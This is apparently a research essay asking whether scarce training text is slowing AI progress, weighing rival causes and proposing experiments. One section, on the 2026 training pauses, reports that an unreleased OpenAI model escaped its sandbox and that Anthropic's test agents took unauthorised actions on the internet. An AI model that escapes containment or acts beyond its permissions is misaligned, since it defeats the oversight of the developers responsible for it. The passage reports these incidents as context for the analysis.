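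Pretraining compute probably also grows more slowly than total training compute, because reinforcement learning takes a rising share. If the total grows fivefold a year and pretraining's share falls from four fifths to a half over two years, pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, the rate that Kim and colleagues use. The need for text then doubles each year instead of growing 2.24-fold. The supply of web text is also growing, by 3 per cent a year according to Kim and colleagues. This slightly lowers the required yearly rise in data efficiency, from 2.24-fold to 2.17-fold if pretraining compute grows fivefold a year.

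The largest omission is what happens after pretraining. A developer whose progress in pretraining slows to 40 per cent of its former pace may still release better models as quickly as before by using reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. How much overall progress slows depends on how much of the earlier improvement came from pretraining, and developers don't publish that share.

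## What evidence would show that data is the cause of a slowdown?

If leading models begin to improve more slowly, the slower trend won't show on its own that text is the reason. The direct test would be to give a developer more text and see whether her models return to their former pace. In the scaling law, a one per cent increase in text lowers the loss by about 0.01 × βB/D^β, and a one per cent increase in model size lowers it by about 0.01 × αA/N^α. Each takes one per cent more compute. A data shortage is therefore *binding* when

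βB/D^β > αA/N^α

and the developer can't get the extra text.

Suppose Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on the same 15 trillion tokens as the smaller ones. By the corrected constants in the previous section, extra text would have helped that model three quarters as much as extra parameters, so text was not yet the main constraint for Meta in 2024. For a model with 150 trillion parameters and 300 trillion tokens, extra text would help twice as much as extra parameters. Outsiders don't know the constants for a leading developer's current methods, so they have to rely on indirect signs, some of which can have other causes.

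### Rival explanations

| Cause of the slowdown | What one would expect to see | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of text | larger models on repeated text, fewer tokens per parameter | new text, or methods that need less |
| Shortage of chips or power | training runs stop growing while usable text remains | more chips |
| Cost of serving customers | smaller models, more tokens per parameter | cheaper serving |
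| Saturated benchmarks | scores bunch near the maximum while loss keeps falling | harder tests |
| Exhausted ideas | new recipes stop beating old ones on the same text | a new method |
| Deliberate pauses | a gap with known dates, then the former rate | resumed training |

A developer short of chips leaves usable text out of training, whereas one short of text has spare chips, which it can use to repeat text, rewrite it or train ensembles of models. Anthropic, at least, is short of chips. It said in its filing for a stock-market listing that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could provide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A shortage of chips can also slow progress without shrinking the largest training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, so a developer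 short of chips might keep its largest run and test fewer ideas, which would look to outsiders as if it had run out of ideas.

Serving costs push developers towards smaller models overtrained on more text, the opposite of what a text shortage would do. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Serving costs therefore probably limit the size of its models less than they did. The shortage of chips still limits model size, because the same chips can serve fewer customers with a larger model.

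A test saturates when scores get so close to the maximum that further gains in ability barely raise them. By the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model whose ability starts level with a test's difficulty and then rises two units at a time scores 50, 88, 98 and 99.8 per cent, so the same gain in ability adds 38 points at first but less than 2 at the end. A harder test would show the progress again, whereas if a shortage of training text were the cause, scores on the harder test would flatten too.

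The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that researchers have run out of ideas. If they had, new training methods would no longer beat old ones on a fixed dataset, but adding new text would help as much as ever. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have kept cutting training compute with the dataset fixed, so ideas haven't run out at that small scale. But some improvements show their value only in larger models trained on more text. If the supply of text stops growing, researchers may never find those improvements, and it would then be hard to tell whether text or ideas had run out first.

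### GPT-5's training compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes a real case that could pass for a data shortage. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released six months after GPT-4.5, very likely used less than GPT-4.5 had. To keep to the trend it would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

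Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a better use for its compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. To illustrate, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

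OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time, more experiments and possibly more post-training data than OpenAI had, while competitors were gaining customers. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster. In this account, the scarce data was tasks and examples for post-training rather than web text.

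The compute behind OpenAI's flagship models fell in 2025 after earlier growth, but that alone was not evidence that a shortage of training text was slowing progress. The company's total spending on compute for research and development was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 scored almost 13 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

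*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimates how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released the models within eight months, so their software differed little. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and improved on it by at least as much as the Llama trend predicts. If a shortage of data had been holding it back, it should have improved less. But OpenAI also had almost two years of software improvements between the two models. If those improvements were large, GPT-4.5 should have beaten the trend, and only matching it would be a shortfall.

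The change of strategy is therefore weak evidence either way, because a developer with plenty of text would have wanted a 90% saving as much as one that had run out. Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon make up much of the total. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, unless limits on pretraining data or reinforcement learning environments proved tighter than it expected. Knowing how much compute and how many distinct tokens were used to train GPT-6 Astra would help test this.

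### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training twice for safety or security reasons.

| Developer | What stopped | Dates | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning for models due for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | announced 18 August; largest run restarted 28 August | over |
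| Anthropic | higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | disclosed 31 August; several weeks | probably over |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models | 20 September to 1 October | over |
| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | in force |

OpenAI first paused training after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic first paused for a similar reason, after agents in its test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI's second pause, which followed another unauthorised connection, lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after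 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out and repaired the flaws they found before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Only Anthropic's second stoppage clearly affected pretraining. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company delayed the start by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with progress by January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. The company's filing before its stock-market debut on 19 November had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, which NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* says was meant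 to prevent theft of the parameters. Amodei may have been announcing the same delay or an extension of it.

These pauses are short compared with the trends. When the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year, eleven days amount to about half a point and six weeks to about 1.7 points. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length is a large setback in a race, but it would hardly be visible on a chart covering several years.

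The shape of the trend should help to distinguish a pause in training from a shortage of data. If training stops for six weeks and then continues as before, every later model arrives six weeks late but the yearly gain stays the same, whereas a shortage of text reduces the yearly gain. The two are harder to tell apart when a company also reassigns its staff. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. This could lower the yearly gain for as long as it lasts, even with no shortage of data. It would then make sense to look at developers that neither paused nor moved staff.

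### Signs of a binding shortage

One of the earliest signs of a data shortage would be developers repeating ordinary web text in training. Training on the same text four times barely reduces performance, so a developer short of text would repeat it at least that much before accepting worse results. DeepSeek went through its corpus about once for V4, which suggests it was not short of text. Repeating small, valuable sources is much weaker evidence of a shortage, since Sedova and colleagues found it useful even when other text was unlimited.

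A developer may also loosen its quality filter. In Sedova and colleagues' experiments, training on pages from the top 5 per cent by quality gave the best results up to about 5 billion tokens. Beyond that, pages from the top 10 per cent did better because the model repeated them less. Developers with larger runs are therefore likely to accept lower-quality pages as text becomes scarce. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because developers seldom describe their filters in enough detail.

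If data is the constraint, the number of training tokens per parameter should fall, because a developer without more text can only enlarge the model. At DeepSeek the ratio has risen, from about 400 tokens per active parameter for V3 to about 670 for V4-Pro. This could mean that DeepSeek is saving on serving costs, or that it has too few chips for a larger model. But DeepSeek has much less compute than the leading American developers, so the ratio for a recent GPT, Claude or Gemini model would be far more informative.

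If a shortage of data is causing a slowdown, spending on data should rise faster than spending on compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its spending on data would have had to grow nearly fivefold in that year to keep pace. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending $1 billion a year on reinforcement learning environments. If it did, that was less than a tenth of its spending on this compute at the 2026 rate. Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions, but it would take figures for several years to show whether data's share is rising. Much of this money pays for tasks and expert examples, so an increase would be stronger evidence that existing data lacks certain skills than that web pages are running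 short.

If a lack of data is slowing progress, models should improve more slowly in languages and fields where text is already scarce than in those with plenty. Models have improved especially fast at programming, even though there is far less public code than web text. This counts against the data explanation, but less than it seems to, because developers can also buy private code, and a computer can check the programs that models write.

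Testing leading models each year on the same mathematics problems in English and Swahili could help show whether a shortage of data is slowing progress. Mathematics makes the comparison fairer because the answers are the same in both languages and a program can check them equally well. A shortage of chips should slow progress in both languages. Developers had probably already used most of the available Swahili text, so a new shortage of English text should slow progress in English more, bringing its yearly gain closer to Swahili's. The problems would have to be hard enough to keep the English scores well below the maximum. Nobody seems to have tracked this over several generations of leading models.

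Swahili scores could keep rising even with no new Swahili text, because larger models learn more from a scarce source, as Sedova and colleagues found with German. Improvement alone therefore doesn't show that a language has enough text, so the useful measure is the difference between the two rates of improvement.

Larger models should also improve less than before at predicting *held-out text*, which is text kept out of training. This sign appears late. By the corrected constants, the first tenfold increase in compute after a developer reaches the limit of 300 trillion tokens lowers loss only about 10 per cent less than it would with enough text, a difference outsiders could hardly detect. The next tenfold increase lowers loss 40 per cent less than it would with enough text. OpenAI's loss curve shows the opposite, with loss falling faster in 2026 than in earlier years. But OpenAI measured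 loss on code and compared models with different training methods, so better methods could hide a shortage.

### Signs that efficiency is compensating

If better methods are making up for a shortage, new models should reach the abilities of old ones with fewer distinct tokens. Public token totals aren't enough to check this. Developers would have to report how many distinct tokens of human text went into each model, including, for distilled models, the text used to train the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the compute, but that 3 per cent doesn't include what went into training the teacher.

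Continued gains on a fixed dataset would be better evidence. Each year, researchers would train a model with the newest methods on the same dataset, using as much compute as helps, and record the lowest loss and best test scores. This would rule out gains from a bigger crawl or better filtering of new pages. The rules would also have to ban using outside models to teach the new model or rewrite the data. The NanoGPT speedrun has a fixed dataset but rewards short training time, so it favours methods that save compute. Q Labs' experiments on 100 million tokens come closer to this test because they allow far more compute than a normal run would use.

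If data efficiency on the frozen corpus had been rising 1.6-fold a year while text was plentiful, it would have to rise about 3.6-fold a year afterwards to fully offset the shortage, by the calculation in the previous section.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The visible signs of a data shortage depend on what developers choose to publish, but researchers can create a shortage on purpose and see what relieves it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. The training took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or roughly 10^18 per dollar. The cost estimates below use that rate and leave out salaries, failed runs and the search for good settings, which could make the totals several times higher.

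Researchers could first repeat Patel and Han's comparison of recipes and corpora at larger scale. At about $1 per 10^18 operations, the largest runs in the original comparison would cost about $10 each. Running all 49 combinations at 10^22 operations would cost about $490,000. Running only four combinations at 10^24 operations, with an old and a new recipe each trained on an old and a new corpus, would cost about $4 million. The older recipe would probably have to be one from 2022, as in Millidge's proposal, since GPT-2's may not train stably at that size. Epoch AI wants experiments like these to include post-training, which existing ones leave out.

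Even a run of 10^24 operations needs only 1.8 trillion tokens, too few to exhaust a large corpus. Researchers could instead test each filter on a random thousandth of the web's usable text, or 100 billion tokens. A filter that keeps the best tenth leaves 10 billion tokens. A compute-optimal run of 10^22 operations needs about 180 billion, so it would make 18 passes over the selected text, compared with not quite two over the whole sample. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, a selected token would then have to be 1.6 times as useful as an average one for training on the selected text to match training on the whole sample.

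If the newer corpus loses its lead once its pages have to repeat, past gains from data came at least partly from a supply of text that developers are using up. If the newer recipe's lead grows in the same runs, newer methods are making up for some of the loss. The small web reproduces the repetition that a leading developer would face, but a model with 9 billion parameters may respond to it differently from one with trillions.

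A second experiment would hold the number of distinct tokens fixed while compute grows, as Kim and colleagues did with 200 million tokens. The table scales up their largest setup, with 7 parameters per token, 8 passes over the data for a single model, and 16 for each member of an ensemble.

| Distinct tokens | Parameters per model | Cost of one model | Cost of an ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
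| 200 million | 1.4 billion | $13 | $130 |
| 10 billion | 70 billion | $34,000 | $340,000 |
| 100 billion | 700 billion | $3.4 million | $34 million |

A control run would train on fresh text at every step. The difference between its loss and that of the run on fixed text shows how much the shortage raises the loss at each level of compute. Training an older recipe in the same way shows how much of that increase newer methods have removed. If the ensemble trained on 100 billion tokens still matches a standard model trained on almost four times as much text, we can extrapolate to the whole web with more confidence. If the saving shrinks steadily as the amount of text grows, leading developers can't count on it. If more compute stops helping on fixed text but still helps on fresh text, the shortage of text is the cause, because nothing else differs between the runs.

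The third experiment would withhold text from one field while everything else grows. It could follow the design of Sedova and colleagues, who limited mathematics text to 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens, with plenty of other web text, and trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. Training a model the size of their largest, 805 million parameters, would cost about $400. The best loss they could reach fell in a regular way as they added either parameters or distinct mathematics text.

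A larger version of this experiment might withhold chemistry text. Researchers would train six models, each with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. They would include 1 per cent, 10 per cent or all of the available chemistry text, and train one model at each level with an older recipe and one with a newer recipe. The six runs would cost about $360,000 in total. Researchers would test each model on unpublished chemistry questions and on questions from other fields.

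If chemistry scores fell sharply under both the older and newer training recipes while other scores held, a shortage of chemistry text would be limiting the models, and newer methods would not yet make up for it. If the newer recipe did as well with a tenth of the chemistry text as the older one did with all of it, it would be ten times as data-efficient in that field. If scores barely fell under either recipe, the models would be learning most of what the questions require from neighbouring fields, and a shortage in one field would matter little. Researchers could also add reinforcement learning on chemistry problems with checkable answers. If that restored the lost scores, developers could make up for missing text by building more such problems. If it helped only the models trained on plenty of chemistry text, reinforcement learning would still depend on that text.
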